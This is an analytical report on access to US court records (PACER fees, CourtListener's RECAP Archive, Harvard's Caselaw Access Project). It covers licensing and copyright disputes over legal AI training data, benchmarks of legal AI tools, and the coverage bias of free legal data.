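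Security is a better reason for replacing the system than for charging readers. PACER has had security flaws, and in 2021 the courts hurriedly introduced new safeguards for sensitive records after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into many organisations through a software supplier. The public can't read sealed records on PACER, so fees for public records protect sealed ones only by helping to pay for better software. The judiciary could fairly object that one central system would be a more attractive target than many separate ones. The bill would require the Administrative Office to consult the government's cybersecurity agencies and, with some room for exceptions, to meet the standards that apply to them.

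Similar bills have failed since at least 2020. The Senate sent this one to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if Congress passed it this month, free access would begin in December 2031 at the earliest, just as the 12-cent fee is due to expire.

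## What can be had without paying?

Anyone can download judges' opinions by the million, in bulk files with no known copyright restrictions. Filings are free only if someone has already bought them or passed them on, and most readers can then fetch only a limited number a day by program. Free Law Project publishes both on its site CourtListener, where the material from PACER makes up the RECAP Archive. (The name is PACER spelled backwards.)

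### A library login

In 2007 the courts announced a trial of free PACER access at 17 libraries. Steve Schultze, a campaigner for open records, wrote a program that downloaded documents automatically and planned to send volunteers into the libraries with copies on thumb drives. In the summer of 2008 he described the plan to Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who died in 2013 while under indictment over a later bulk download of academic articles.

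Swartz improved the program and found a quicker way to use it. A librarian in Sacramento logged in a friend of his, who copied the cookie, a small piece of data PACER used to recognise the library's account. The cookie worked from any computer, so Swartz could run the program on rented Amazon servers and send someone to the library once a week for a new cookie. He did not have the library's permission, though Carl Malamud, who ran the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org and had offered to store the documents, had told him to get it.

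On 29 September 2008 court administrators noticed that the Sacramento library had run up $1.5 million in charges, which nobody had to pay under the free trial, and closed its account. By then Swartz had 2.7 million documents. Timothy B. Lee calculated in *The inside story of Aaron Swartz's campaign to liberate court filings* that this was less than one percent of PACER, not the fifth that press reports had given. The FBI and the Justice Department investigated but had dropped the case by April 2009.

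Malamud spent most of October 2008 searching the documents for Social Security numbers and other sensitive details, and found problems in about 1,600 of them, or roughly one in 1,700. At that rate, the 600,000 paid documents in 100,000 wage cases would include about 350 with details that should have been redacted, a risk for anyone who trains a model on filings.

Lee, Schultze and Harlan Yu, all at Princeton, then built RECAP, a Firefox extension that let PACER users share the documents they bought. They stocked it in advance with the documents from Public.Resource.Org. The collection had passed a million documents by August 2009, according to Free Law Project's *A Million Documents At Your Fingertips*, and almost all of them came from eight of the 94 federal district courts.

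### How a document gets into the archive

Around 30,000 people now use the extension, according to Free Law Project. Suppose a reporter using it buys the company's 42-page brief in the wage case for $3.00. The extension sends a copy to the archive, and the next extension user who looks for the brief on PACER sees that a free copy exists.

Lawyers can contribute without spending anything. If the worker's lawyer has set up the @recap.email service, Free Law Project also receives her e-mail notices of new filings and adds the documents to the archive. Courts have issued warnings about the organisation's systems, and in 2023 Lissner replied that the courts were right to take sealed documents seriously.

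Free Law Project also collects what PACER gives away. Every night its programs download each document that a district or bankruptcy court clerk has marked as an opinion. Lissner reported in *We Have Every Free PACER Opinion on CourtListener.com* that the first pass took nearly a year and collected about 3.4 million orders and opinions from about 1.5 million cases. Other programs copy the basic details of new cases, such as the name, number and filing date, and read the news feeds in which most district courts list their latest docket entries.

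Some of this collecting looks close to what PACER's policy defines as misuse of the free parts of the system. But Free Law Project describes it openly on its website, so the courts presumably know about it and tolerate it.

The record of the wage case would therefore reach the archive in pieces:

| Document | What arrives automatically | What needs a buyer or a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Docket sheet | Case name, number and dates; new entries, if the court has a feed | The complete sheet |
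| Complaint | Nothing | Everything |
| Motion, brief, opposition and reply | Nothing | Everything |
| Opinion | Everything, if the clerk marked it correctly | An opinion the clerk failed to mark |

Several kinds of buyer supply the right-hand column. Many organisations buy from PACER with Free Law Project's software, which adds their purchases to the archive. Clients hire Free Law Project to buy thousands of items, as the start-up interested in labour cases did. Its bots, which post important new filings on social media, buy the documents they post. Users can also request a document through Pray & Pay, which spreads the cost of buying from PACER among volunteers. CourtListener checks cases more often if they are popular or if users have set alerts on them, so its record of a famous lawsuit grows much faster than its record of an ordinary overtime claim.

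On a typical day the archive gains thousands of documents and around 100,000 docket entries, so for most entries a reader can see that somebody filed something but can't open it.

The Supreme Court is an exception because it posts its filings on its website for free. In 2026 Free Law Project added the Court's dockets, briefs, motions and orders from 2000 onward to the archive, according to its *Legal Data Resources*. Anyone repeating Woo and colleagues' work on Supreme Court briefs would find the material easily, but the same search for employment lawyers' trial court briefs would find only those that other people had happened to buy.

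### Forty thousand law books

American courts have long relied on publishers to print their decisions in reporters, numbered series of books that lawyers cite by volume and page. Harvard Law School Library owned nearly all of these books, and the Caselaw Access Project scanned them. The project began with a contract that gave a private company a temporary advantage.

According to Ziegler (2024), who led the project for almost eight years, Harvard supplied the books and ran the scanning. Ravel Law, a start-up that sold legal research tools, paid for the scanning in return for the exclusive right to use the data commercially until March 2024. Harvard's negotiators expected a large publisher to buy Ravel, so they added a clause that if Ravel or a later owner stopped giving the public access, it would lose its exclusive right and all the data would become free at once. LexisNexis, one of the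 largest legal publishers, bought Ravel in 2017 and, Ziegler says, did only what the contract required.

The library's staff scanned 38.6 million pages from 39,796 books. They cut off the spines, fed the loose pages through a high-speed scanner, then vacuum-sealed each book and sent it to a limestone mine in Kentucky.

Publishers add short summaries of the legal points in a case, called headnotes, and claim copyright in them. The project had to remove these from every book still in copyright before anyone could publish the text, and Ziegler says the effort forced compromises elsewhere. Nobody corrected the mistakes that the text-recognition software made in the opinions themselves, though he considers its output good enough for most purposes. Scanning also stopped in 2018, so the newest decisions were missing.

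Harvard opened the collection to the public in late 2018, but the Caselaw Access Project's *Terms of Use* limited each person to the full text of 500 cases a day. At that rate, downloading all of the nearly 7 million decisions would have taken about 38 years. Approved researchers could get everything, and the project's *Access Limits* exempted cases from Illinois, Arkansas, New Mexico and North Carolina, which published their new decisions in a suitable free format. Companies had to negotiate with Ravel.

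The limits ended on 1 March 2024, and the whole collection became free for any use. The contract had delayed this by about six years, but Ziegler believes the project had no real chance without a partner like Ravel. Free Law Project has since merged the decisions into CourtListener (Lissner, 2024, *All the Case Law*).

Free Law Project is now scanning the volumes that appeared after Harvard stopped. It already collects new decisions with about 200 programs that check court websites, but these copies usually lack the volume and page numbers that lawyers need. About 20 states solve this problem by giving each decision a citation that doesn't depend on a book. For the rest, someone has to buy the books. *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) reported more than 200,000 pages scanned by April and a goal of 2.5 million by the autumn. Blackletter, a machine-learning program,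 finds and removes the publishers' additions, a task that took Harvard a lot of labour.

### The quarterly files

On the last day of each quarter, Free Law Project exports much of the CourtListener database as a set of files that anyone can download. The next set is due on 31 December 2026. Free Law Project's *Bulk Legal Data* lists the contents:

- the text of opinions, with a table showing which opinion cites which
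- parentheticals, the short descriptions that judges write of earlier cases when they cite them
- dockets, but only case-level details such as the name and number
- data on oral arguments, judges and judges' financial disclosures

The free files don't include the text of complaints, motions and briefs. They also omit individual docket entries, so they would show that a wage case existed but not that the worker filed an opposition.

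The opinions in Free Law Project's quarterly files come from its case law database, which covers more than nine million decisions. The project puts what it collects from PACER each night in the RECAP Archive. The two overlap, but the quarterly files may not include all the everyday rulings of trial judges.

The files are free of known copyright restrictions, so a company can train a model on them and sell the model without asking anyone. Free Law Project also gives away embeddings for its case law, which developers would otherwise have to compute. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that a search program can find similar ones. The full set takes up about 2 terabytes, and each download costs Free Law Project about $200 in Amazon fees.

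### Filings, one request at a time

Programs can get filings from the RECAP Archive only through an API. Until May 2026, this access required special permission or a partnership agreement. Whiston (2026) then announced in *Full CourtListener Data Access via API Now Included with Membership* that every account would have access. In the same announcement, Free Law Project lowered the limit on requests, which had been 5,000 an hour for new users on the data open to them. It said it did this to protect its computers, because AI had widened the range of people who can write programs.

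The table shows the limits that Free Law Project listed at the end of November 2026. The last column is the time needed to collect the 600,000 paid documents from 100,000 wage cases, if each request returned one document and the archive had them all.

| Membership | Price a month | Requests a day | Time for 600,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | 125 | 13 years |
| Tier 1 | $10 | 300 | 5½ years |
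| Tier 2 | $25 | 600 | 2¾ years |
| Tier 3 | $50 | 1,000 | 20 months |
| Tier 4 | $100 | 1,400 | 14 months |

The same number of requests would have taken five days at the old rate of 5,000 an hour. A good programmer might need fewer, because one request can return several records.

Even 14 months at the highest tier would cost less than $1,500, compared with $1.18 million on PACER. But the archive won't have most of the documents, and membership restricts what a company could do with the API. Under Free Law Project's *Membership-Based API Usage Restrictions*, members can't use the API to run a product that brings in revenue, or to build tools for an organisation, even a nonprofit that never sells them. Law firms with more than five lawyers have to talk to Free Law Project about a commercial agreement. Nobody may open several accounts to get around the limits. Students, journalists and unfunded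 start-ups with no revenue may use the API, and academics get a free membership with a higher limit.

These terms have no separate rule about training models. A start-up with neither funding nor revenue could apparently train one on filings, but it would need a commercial agreement before using the API to support a paid product.

Free Law Project will negotiate higher limits for paying customers. It also offers them a live copy of its database that they can search without restriction, as described in its *Legal APIs and Data*. It does not publish a price for either.

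### Asking through an AI assistant

Since 12 May 2026, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, have been able to access the archive from inside it. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for linking assistants to outside data and tools. ChatGPT users can connect too. Google's product for law firms and corporate legal departments gained the same link on 25 August, according to Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026).

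Suppose the worker's lawyer asks Claude whether courts have allowed overtime complaints that name no particular week. Claude turns her question into a search and sends it to CourtListener under her account. CourtListener returns matching opinions and any filings it has, which Claude reads to write an answer. Claude can also check each citation against the database. O'Diah (2026) explains in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect* that the developers built dedicated tools for common jobs, such as searching and checking citations, and two general tools for querying everything else.

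This is retrieval, so the model stays the same. The lawyer can open the cases herself and will see rulings issued after the model's training ended. But the assistant reads only what the search returns, and its requests count toward the same daily limit as any other program's, which is 125 for a lawyer without a membership. (Free Law Project doubled the limits for a month in the summer to attract users.) With 125 requests a day, the assistant can't compare every lawsuit in a trial court with thousands of earlier ones, as Lera and colleagues did. Retrieval also wouldn't teach it what ordinary employment briefs have in common, however many requests it made.

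LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) describes a test in which Claude immediately summarised a copyright lawsuit and listed the five latest entries on its docket. The reviewer was impressed, but the test was brief. O'Diah argues that an answer built on verified data is "categorically different" from one that relies on the model alone. That seems right about whether a case exists, but it is less clear about what the case means, because a model can find a real opinion and still misread it. O'Diah also says that, at least at first, the connection will be most helpful to people who already know how to work with legal data.

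### Other people's purchases

The free archives have collected a great deal on very little money. Free Law Project estimates that its archive, CourtListener, has more than 99 percent of the precedential decisions published in the United States. CourtListener also has basic data on nearly every federal case. Free Law Project spent $997,897 in 2024 and took in $1,347,431, according to Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax filings. PACER collects more than a hundred times that revenue in fees.

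Free Law Project can't afford a complete record on that budget. At Lissner's estimate of 91 cents for an average document, its entire spending for 2024 would have bought about 1.1 million documents, while parties file tens of millions a year. The archive has millions of the billion documents in PACER. Even if it had 50 million, that would be only 5 percent.

The RECAP Archive grows mainly because other people pay PACER, and they buy the documents that interest them, which bear little relation to a fair sample of cases. The fee increase in January could slow that growth, since users who buy fewer documents will share fewer. Free Law Project has good reason to charge companies, because commercial agreements bring in some money and data. If it put every filing in the quarterly files, a large legal publisher could take them for nothing, and Free Law Project would lose one of its few ways to pay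 for more.

Free Law Project's dependence on donations and goodwill matters less for opinions than for filings. Anyone can keep a copy of the quarterly files, and Harvard's collection exists separately, so the opinions would survive if Free Law Project closed or changed its rules. It also sends dockets and opinions to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, for safekeeping. Anyone can read filings on CourtListener's website, but they aren't in the quarterly files, and most people need the API to collect them by program. Free Law Project slowed the API for new users in a single day in May.

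## Who can build legal AI on these terms?

Anyone who can pay for programmers and computing can build legal AI from judges' opinions, because the opinions are available free in bulk. A developer who wants to build it from filings has to buy them, already own them, or handle them for clients. Six kinds of organisation might try, and they start from very different positions.

| Builder | Records it holds | What it pays | What it may do with them |
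|---|---|---|---|
| Legal publishers (Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Bloomberg Law) | Opinions, filings bought over many years, and notes by their own editors | PACER fees for new filings, and the editors' salaries | Train on all of it, and license it to others or refuse |
| Litigation-data firms (such as PacerPro) | Dockets and filings from federal and state courts | PACER fees, and whatever state courts charge | Analyse and resell the documents; training on briefs is probably lawful but untested |
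| General AI laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | Undisclosed | Nothing for opinions; any spending on filings is undisclosed | Train on opinions freely; the law on briefs and publishers' notes is less settled |
| Legal AI start-ups (such as Harvey, Legora and Alexi) | Free or licensed opinions, and their customers' files | From nothing to $900,000 or more for a case law licence | Whatever the licence and the customer allow |
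| Universities | Free opinions, Supreme Court briefs, and some PACER documents | Nothing with a fee exemption, otherwise grant money or a subscription | Publish findings, but not share exempted documents |
| Legal aid and public defender offices | Their own clients' files | Subscriptions, which some lawyers can't afford | Very little, because the files are confidential |

The publishers have mainly time on their side, since they can train on filings that customers asked for years ago without paying again.

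Publishers can also buy their competitors. According to Law360 Pulse's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal*, a California law firm accuses Thomson Reuters of paying $650 million for Casetext, an AI legal research start-up, and then closing the start-up's platform to protect its own research service, Westlaw. The claim is new and no court has ruled on it.

Start-ups can get filings through their customers. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, agreed in August 2026 to connect its product to PacerPro, which collects court filings as they appear. Ambrogi (2026), a paid adviser to PacerPro, explains in *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data* that Harvey will be able to read a new motion together with the earlier briefs and the law firm's previous cases. If the employer's lawyers used both products, Harvey could read the worker's opposition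 soon after she filed it and compare it with every overtime case the firm had handled. As announced, the arrangement retrieves documents for one firm at a time, so it doesn't give Harvey a national collection to train on. Under a June 2025 agreement with LexisNexis, Harvey's users can also get answers drawn from the publisher's case law and statutes.

Public defenders, who represent criminal defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, are unlikely to build anything themselves. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current or former defenders and one investigator, and found that cost was one of the four main barriers to using AI. One lawyer who takes these cases without the support of an office can't afford Westlaw and relies on Fastcase, a database that is free to members of the Washington State Bar. Another needs county approval for any new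 technology. The defenders hold a great many documents, but they said they would never put anything that identifies a client into an AI system without formal approval. Several wanted a tool that kept everything inside their own office. An office could run an open model on its own computers, which might meet that need, but somebody else would have to train the model.

### Studying what is free

Academics have more freedom than defenders, but the price of records still influences what they study. Woo and colleagues chose Supreme Court briefs for BriefMe partly because they were free, though the quality of the writing mattered more.

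The researchers collected about 3,700 briefs from cases argued between October 2017 and March 2024, using a program they wrote because the Court's website had no convenient way to download in bulk. The larger collections of court decisions they list for comparison contain 1.7 million to 25.5 million documents. Price probably doesn't fully explain the difference in size, since opinions are also easier to handle and researchers have worked on them for longer.

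Besides the search for missing cases, BriefMe tests whether a model can write a heading for a section of a brief and supply a missing argument. Headings by OpenAI's general model GPT-4o scored 4.3 out of 5 on average, while the lawyers' own headings averaged 3.4. Another OpenAI model did the scoring and may have been biased toward GPT-4o's style. It also gave 43 percent of the lawyers' headings a score of 3 or less, and the team dropped those from the final dataset. Such low scores are surprising for the country's most accomplished advocates, and they suggest either that the scoring was too harsh or that good briefs often have dull headings.

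On a harder test, in which a model had to find where an argument was missing, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 18 percent of the time. None of these scores measures how well a model would handle a trial court brief about a missed lunch.

Some universities used to get trial court filings through Bloomberg Law, which shared its PACER collection with academics at subscribing institutions and bought documents for them on request. In *As Bloomberg Law imposes caps on PACER access, PACER must support academics*, Lissner reports learning from several people affected that Bloomberg Law capped these purchases in 2020, at $1,500 a year for each user and 30 percent of the subscription fee for each institution.

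At today's prices, a researcher's yearly allowance of $1,500 buys 127 complete records the size of the one in the wage case. Collecting 100,000 such records would use up the allowances of 787 researchers. Lissner had some sympathy for Bloomberg because he had heard of academics who used it to buy more than $100,000 worth of documents. He advised researchers to find grants but added that few foundations are excited about paying PACER fees.

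Bloomberg may have changed the caps since then, but a graduate student choosing a topic in 2020 had good reason to prefer one that needed judicial opinions.

### What a licence allows

Opinions used to be expensive too. In 2017, ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that sold an AI search engine for case law, paid the research company Casemaker $900,000 for its database of opinions and agreed to pay another $50,000 a year for new ones. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, found these figures in a court complaint. ROSS's engine searched about ten million opinions, which cost about nine cents each if they all came from Casemaker. A developer can now download more than nine million opinions from Free Law Project at no charge.

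New decisions are harder to replace, because free copies often lack the volume and page numbers that lawyers cite. ROSS closed its platform in January 2021, and in June 2026 one of its founders asked to restart the updates. By then Casemaker had merged with Fastcase, Fastcase had merged with vLex, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, had bought the combined company. Clio refused, and in October it asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it owes ROSS no new cases.

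ROSS argues that the contract renewed automatically and runs through 2029, because both sides agreed to pause it. Clio replies that the two sides discussed pausing only the invoices, and that ROSS had already stopped paying in 2020. ROSS may keep the opinions it received before it closed, since Clio isn't asking for them back.

Clio is also in a dispute over what AI companies may do with licensed data. Court opinions have no copyright, so a company that sells them has to control their use by contract. In December 2021 Fastcase licensed its US case law to Alexi, a Toronto start-up whose customers sent in legal questions and received research memos. The licence covered "internal research purposes" and excluded "commercial purposes" and any purpose "competitive with Fastcase", according to LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026). In late 2025 Fastcase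 stopped sending new cases and sued.

The published wording does not mention training an AI model, but the two sides blacked out much of their court papers, so other clauses may mention it. In its commentary *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), the law firm Proskauer identifies as a key question whether training counts as "internal research".

Fastcase mainly objects to Alexi's later product, a chat service that answers questions immediately and lets customers open the full text of a case. Fastcase says customers are now doing the research, so the research is no longer internal. Alexi says its software still does all the searching and customers never access the database. It also argues that "commercial purposes" can't mean every paid product, because Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi sold its memos.

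Alexi seems right about the meaning of "commercial", since otherwise it would have bought a licence it could not use. Fastcase has the better argument about competition, because a lawyer who can ask Alexi a question and then read the cases has less need for Fastcase.

The contract also gave any company that acquired Alexi an option to buy Fastcase's whole collection of past cases without restrictions. Alexi alleges that Clio discovered the option while buying vLex and Fastcase for about $1 billion, and that the lawsuit is a pretext to get rid of it. Clio and its companies deny this and say the issue is Alexi's breach. Judge Richard Leon scheduled a hearing in Washington for 8 July 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

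Whoever wins, publishers will probably write their next contracts more clearly. A start-up that depends on one supplier would be wise to check whether its contract lets it train on the data and change its product, and what happens if a competitor buys the supplier.

### Headnotes and briefs

ROSS had judicial opinions, but it needed examples of legal questions matched with good answers. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its material, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, appeals judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes what ROSS did next.

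A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each had a question and four to six passages from opinions, which the contractor labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the writers based thousands of questions on Westlaw's headnotes. If an editor had summarised the wage case as "An overtime complaint must identify a week of more than forty hours," a writer could turn that into a question, and the passage Westlaw linked to the headnote would usually become the "great" answer.

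ROSS's program showed users only passages from opinions, which anyone may copy, and never the headnotes. But in February 2025 a trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld both rulings on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that ROSS had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, to compete directly with it.

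It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges asked the wrong questions (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court doesn't appear to have answered yet.

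The ruling binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and the judges stressed that ROSS's program was not generative AI. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Some critics think the judges should not have protected the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that they misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The criticism has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language. A group of newer legal research companies also supported ROSS on appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation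 Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

The cost of being sued may matter more to a start-up than the law. ROSS blamed the lawsuit when it closed in January 2021, four years before a judge ruled on its fair use defense.

Briefs raise a separate copyright problem, because the lawyers who write them usually own the copyright. Edward White, an Oklahoma lawyer, sued West and LexisNexis for selling access to his briefs. In *White v. West Publishing Corp.* (2014), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan explained why the publishers' copying was fair use. White had written the briefs to win a case, while the publishers had used them to build a searchable research tool. White had lost no clients because of the copying, and there was no market in which he could have licensed the briefs.

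This reasoning probably protects a developer that trains a model to forecast outcomes, since nobody would use a forecast in place of a brief. A program that drafts oppositions for employment lawyers is a harder case, because it competes with the people who wrote its training data, and competition weighed heavily against ROSS. If law firms start selling their old briefs to AI companies, a future plaintiff will also be able to show lost income, which White could not. Rakoff's decision is a trial court ruling, so it doesn't bind other judges.

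### Does owning more data produce better answers?

In tests so far, products from owners of private archives have shown less of an advantage over general models than one might expect if the archives made those products much better.

In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Accuracy counted for half of the score in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). The four AI products scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi still had its licensed feed from Fastcase at the time, so a large commercial database of opinions gave it at most a small lead over ChatGPT.

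Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders took part in the benchmark, so it left out the companies with the largest archives.

An older comparison did include the AI tools of LexisNexis and Westlaw. Cheong and colleagues report that these tools gave incorrect information 17 to 34 percent of the time, against 43 percent for GPT-4. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and general models have improved greatly since.

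A newer test suggests that access to case law is no longer the main obstacle. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models on 413 expert-written questions, giving them a case law search tool and web search. An answer passed only if it met every item on the experts' list. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 177 questions (42.9 percent). Models that searched more or cost more to run were not more accurate, and questions with conflicting authorities were harder than the rest.

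Strict grading explains part of the low score, and newer models would probably do better. But if the models had failed mainly because they couldn't find enough cases, we would expect extra searching to help.

Training a model on legal text helps, at least when the model is small. *LegalOne* (2026) describes three Chinese legal models built from Qwen3, a family of general models. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), clearly beat the general Qwen3 model of the same size and roughly matched one almost five times larger.

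In *LexRubric* (2026), another comparison on Chinese legal tasks, the 8-billion-parameter LegalOne model scored 65.14 percent, the best of the legal models and better than several general ones. But the strongest general models beat most of the legal models, probably because they were larger and newer. Legal training therefore saves computing power. This helps a public defender's office that wants to run a model on its own machines more than it helps a company that can pay for the best general model.

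General models may also be weakening the publishers' hold on annotations. Lawyers have long paid for citators, tools that show whether later courts have overruled or questioned a case, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's and Thomson Reuters's KeyCite. In September 2026 the software company Filevine launched a citator built with AI (Ambrogi, 2026, *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*). Its chief executive says it works as well as either of them or better, though a vendor's claim about its own product is weak evidence. Legora, a Swedish competitor, is hiring lawyers as editors for its own citator (Law360, *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*), which suggests that AI can't yet do the whole job.

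All this is good evidence that private archives matter less than they did when ROSS paid $900,000. But the US tests consist of legal research questions, and a model can mostly answer those from opinions and statutes, which are free. The tests don't include the work for which filings matter most.

The worker's lawyer may want to know how often this judge dismisses overtime complaints that use the word "regularly", and which replies have worked. Many of those rulings are one-line orders, and the arguments are in briefs that someone has to buy. A better general model can't deduce the contents of either. Drozdov and colleagues could give every model a case law search tool, but nobody could supply a comparable tool for trial court briefs without paying for the documents. Lera and colleagues got their documents from commercial providers.

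Companies' actions also suggest that private records have value. Clio has gone to court twice over case law feeds. *Thomson* (2026) compares Thomson-1.0, apparently Thomson Reuters' own model, with leading general models on 2,009 legal tasks and 1,026 general ones. The developers removed the model's legal tools for the comparison because the competitors had nothing comparable, so the developers evidently expected the tools to make a difference.

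The publishers' marketing is harder to assess. LexisNexis, for example, advertises that it can survey the law in all fifty states in minutes, but *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) found few technical details about how the company's system works.

The archives probably give little advantage in answering questions about the law but a large one in forecasting cases or learning how trial lawyers argue. Comparing the same strong model with and without a large collection of filings would settle this, but nobody has published that test.

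### What the leading models have read

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish lists of the documents they used to train their leading models. The training data almost certainly includes many court opinions, which are widely available online. It probably also includes Supreme Court briefs, since they are free and Woo and colleagues mention a 2022 pretraining collection that contains them. It may include the filings on CourtListener's public pages as well.

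Outsiders don't know how many trial court filings the models were trained on, which courts the filings came from, or whether any laboratory has bought documents from PACER or a litigation-data firm. A laboratory could probably afford to, since the largest companies could pay even the $910 million that Lissner gives as the price of all of PACER. Outsiders also don't know whether anyone removed the Social Security numbers that careless lawyers leave in their filings.

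The secrecy makes the models harder to test. If a researcher asks one to predict the result of an old lawsuit, it may have memorized the opinion. Woo and colleagues checked for this by repeating their tests on briefs published after February 2025, and the models did about as well on those.

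## Which cases and people are missing from the free record?

The free record is thinnest for people without lawyers, for prisoners and immigrants, and for almost everyone whose case is in a state trial court. It also has little on disputes that settled or that the defendant never contested. Abolishing the PACER fee would fill some of these gaps, but others exist because judges didn't explain a ruling, because courts keep some files offline, or because nobody went to court.

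### How equal dockets become unequal data

A filing reaches the free archive only after five things have happened. Someone takes a dispute to court, someone writes the document, and the court makes it available to the public online. An outsider then buys it from PACER and shares the copy. (Lawyers in the case sometimes share their own copies, and opinions skip the buying because they are free.)

For any group of cases, the share that ends up in the archive is the product of the shares that get through each step:

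share in archive = filed × written × online × bought × shared

Modest differences at two steps can therefore become a large difference at the end. Suppose a federal court receives 1,000 lawsuits between companies and 1,000 lawsuits by people without lawyers. Every case has a complaint, and PACER has them all, so only the last two steps matter. These figures are invented:

| | Commercial cases | Self-represented cases |
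|---|---|---|
| Complaint available on PACER | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| An outsider buys a document | 800 | 200 |
| The buyer shares it | 500 | 50 |
| Share of the archive's cases | 91% | 9% |

Outsiders are four times as likely to buy a document from a commercial case as from a self-represented one, since competitors, investors and trade reporters follow commercial cases. Buyers are also two and a half times as likely to share the documents they buy from commercial cases. As a result, the archive has ten commercial cases for every self-represented one, although the court received equal numbers. Statisticians call this coverage bias, a systematic difference between the cases in a collection and the cases courts handle.

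Michalski (2022) calculated that self-represented litigants had recently filed more than a quarter of the civil cases in federal district courts, not counting prisoners' cases. The full share is higher because prisoners usually have no lawyer either.

### What people buy and share

Free Law Project warns that because much of its archive is crowdsourced, "it's difficult to know where the data is deep or shallow". Many journalists use its browser extension, so the documents collected through it are among the most newsworthy in the country.

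The archive's programs add to the imbalance by checking popular cases and cases with alerts more often. Unless someone set an alert on the warehouse worker's lawsuit, the archive would depend on the court's news feed and on people who happened to buy documents from the case.

Paying clients also decide what the archive contains. A start-up once wanted labour cases, so an overtime complaint from 2015 is probably much easier to find than a complaint about prison conditions from the same courthouse.

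In May 2019, Free Law Project downloaded nearly all the dockets of civil cases filed in federal district courts between 1 January 2016 and 9 November 2018, but left out civil rights cases, prisoners' petitions and patent cases. Anyone using this collection to study how long lawsuits take or how often they settle would learn nothing about prisoners who said guards had beaten them or workers who alleged racial discrimination.

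The exclusions may only reflect what one client needed, since Free Law Project often builds such collections to order. They matter more for prisoners than for patent litigants. Companies follow patent litigation closely, so other purchases have probably filled part of that gap, but few people have a commercial reason to buy a prisoner's petition.

Two later collections are broader. In early 2021 Free Law Project gathered the name, dates and judge of every unsealed civil, criminal and bankruptcy case on PACER, about 60 million, for a large media organisation. Two years later it added short descriptions of about 150 million documents, taken from more than three million news feeds that a contributor called Troller BK had saved. Both collections include prisoners and civil rights plaintiffs, but neither contains the text of any filing, so a developer can see that a prisoner sued a warden but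 not what he alleged.

No published study seems to have measured how many filings the archive has for each type of case. The ten-to-one ratio in the example shows how the bias arises, but the real ratio could be smaller or larger.

### Opinions as a sample of what courts do

Anyone can download judges' opinions for free, so buyers' interests can't distort a collection of them. But judges write opinions for only some of their rulings, and they don't choose which ones at random.

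Hoffman and colleagues, who found full reasons for only 3 percent of trial court orders, classified about 81 percent of all the orders as housekeeping, such as setting a schedule or approving a settlement. In 496 of the 980 cases, just over half, the judge issued only housekeeping orders, so a collection of opinions would have nothing from those cases.

The study's 178 opinions were also a skewed sample of the contested orders. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania produced one opinion for every 2.6 cases, and the Northern District of California one for every 12.4. A model trained on both courts' opinions would therefore have nearly five times as many opinions per case from the Pennsylvania court. Rulings that usually end a lawsuit, such as summary judgment (a decision without a trial, when the important facts aren't in dispute), made up a quarter of contested orders but 42 percent of the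 opinions.

With the court and the type of ruling held constant, judges wrote more opinions in contract and labour cases and fewer in injury cases and prisoners' habeas petitions, which challenge the lawfulness of someone's detention. Judges are therefore relatively likely to explain their rulings on claims like the warehouse worker's. The lawyers' wealth made no difference once Hoffman and colleagues controlled for these factors.

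The cases date from 2003 and come from only four courts. Still, earlier research also found that Pennsylvania's judges wrote more than Maryland's, so the courts' habits seem to last.

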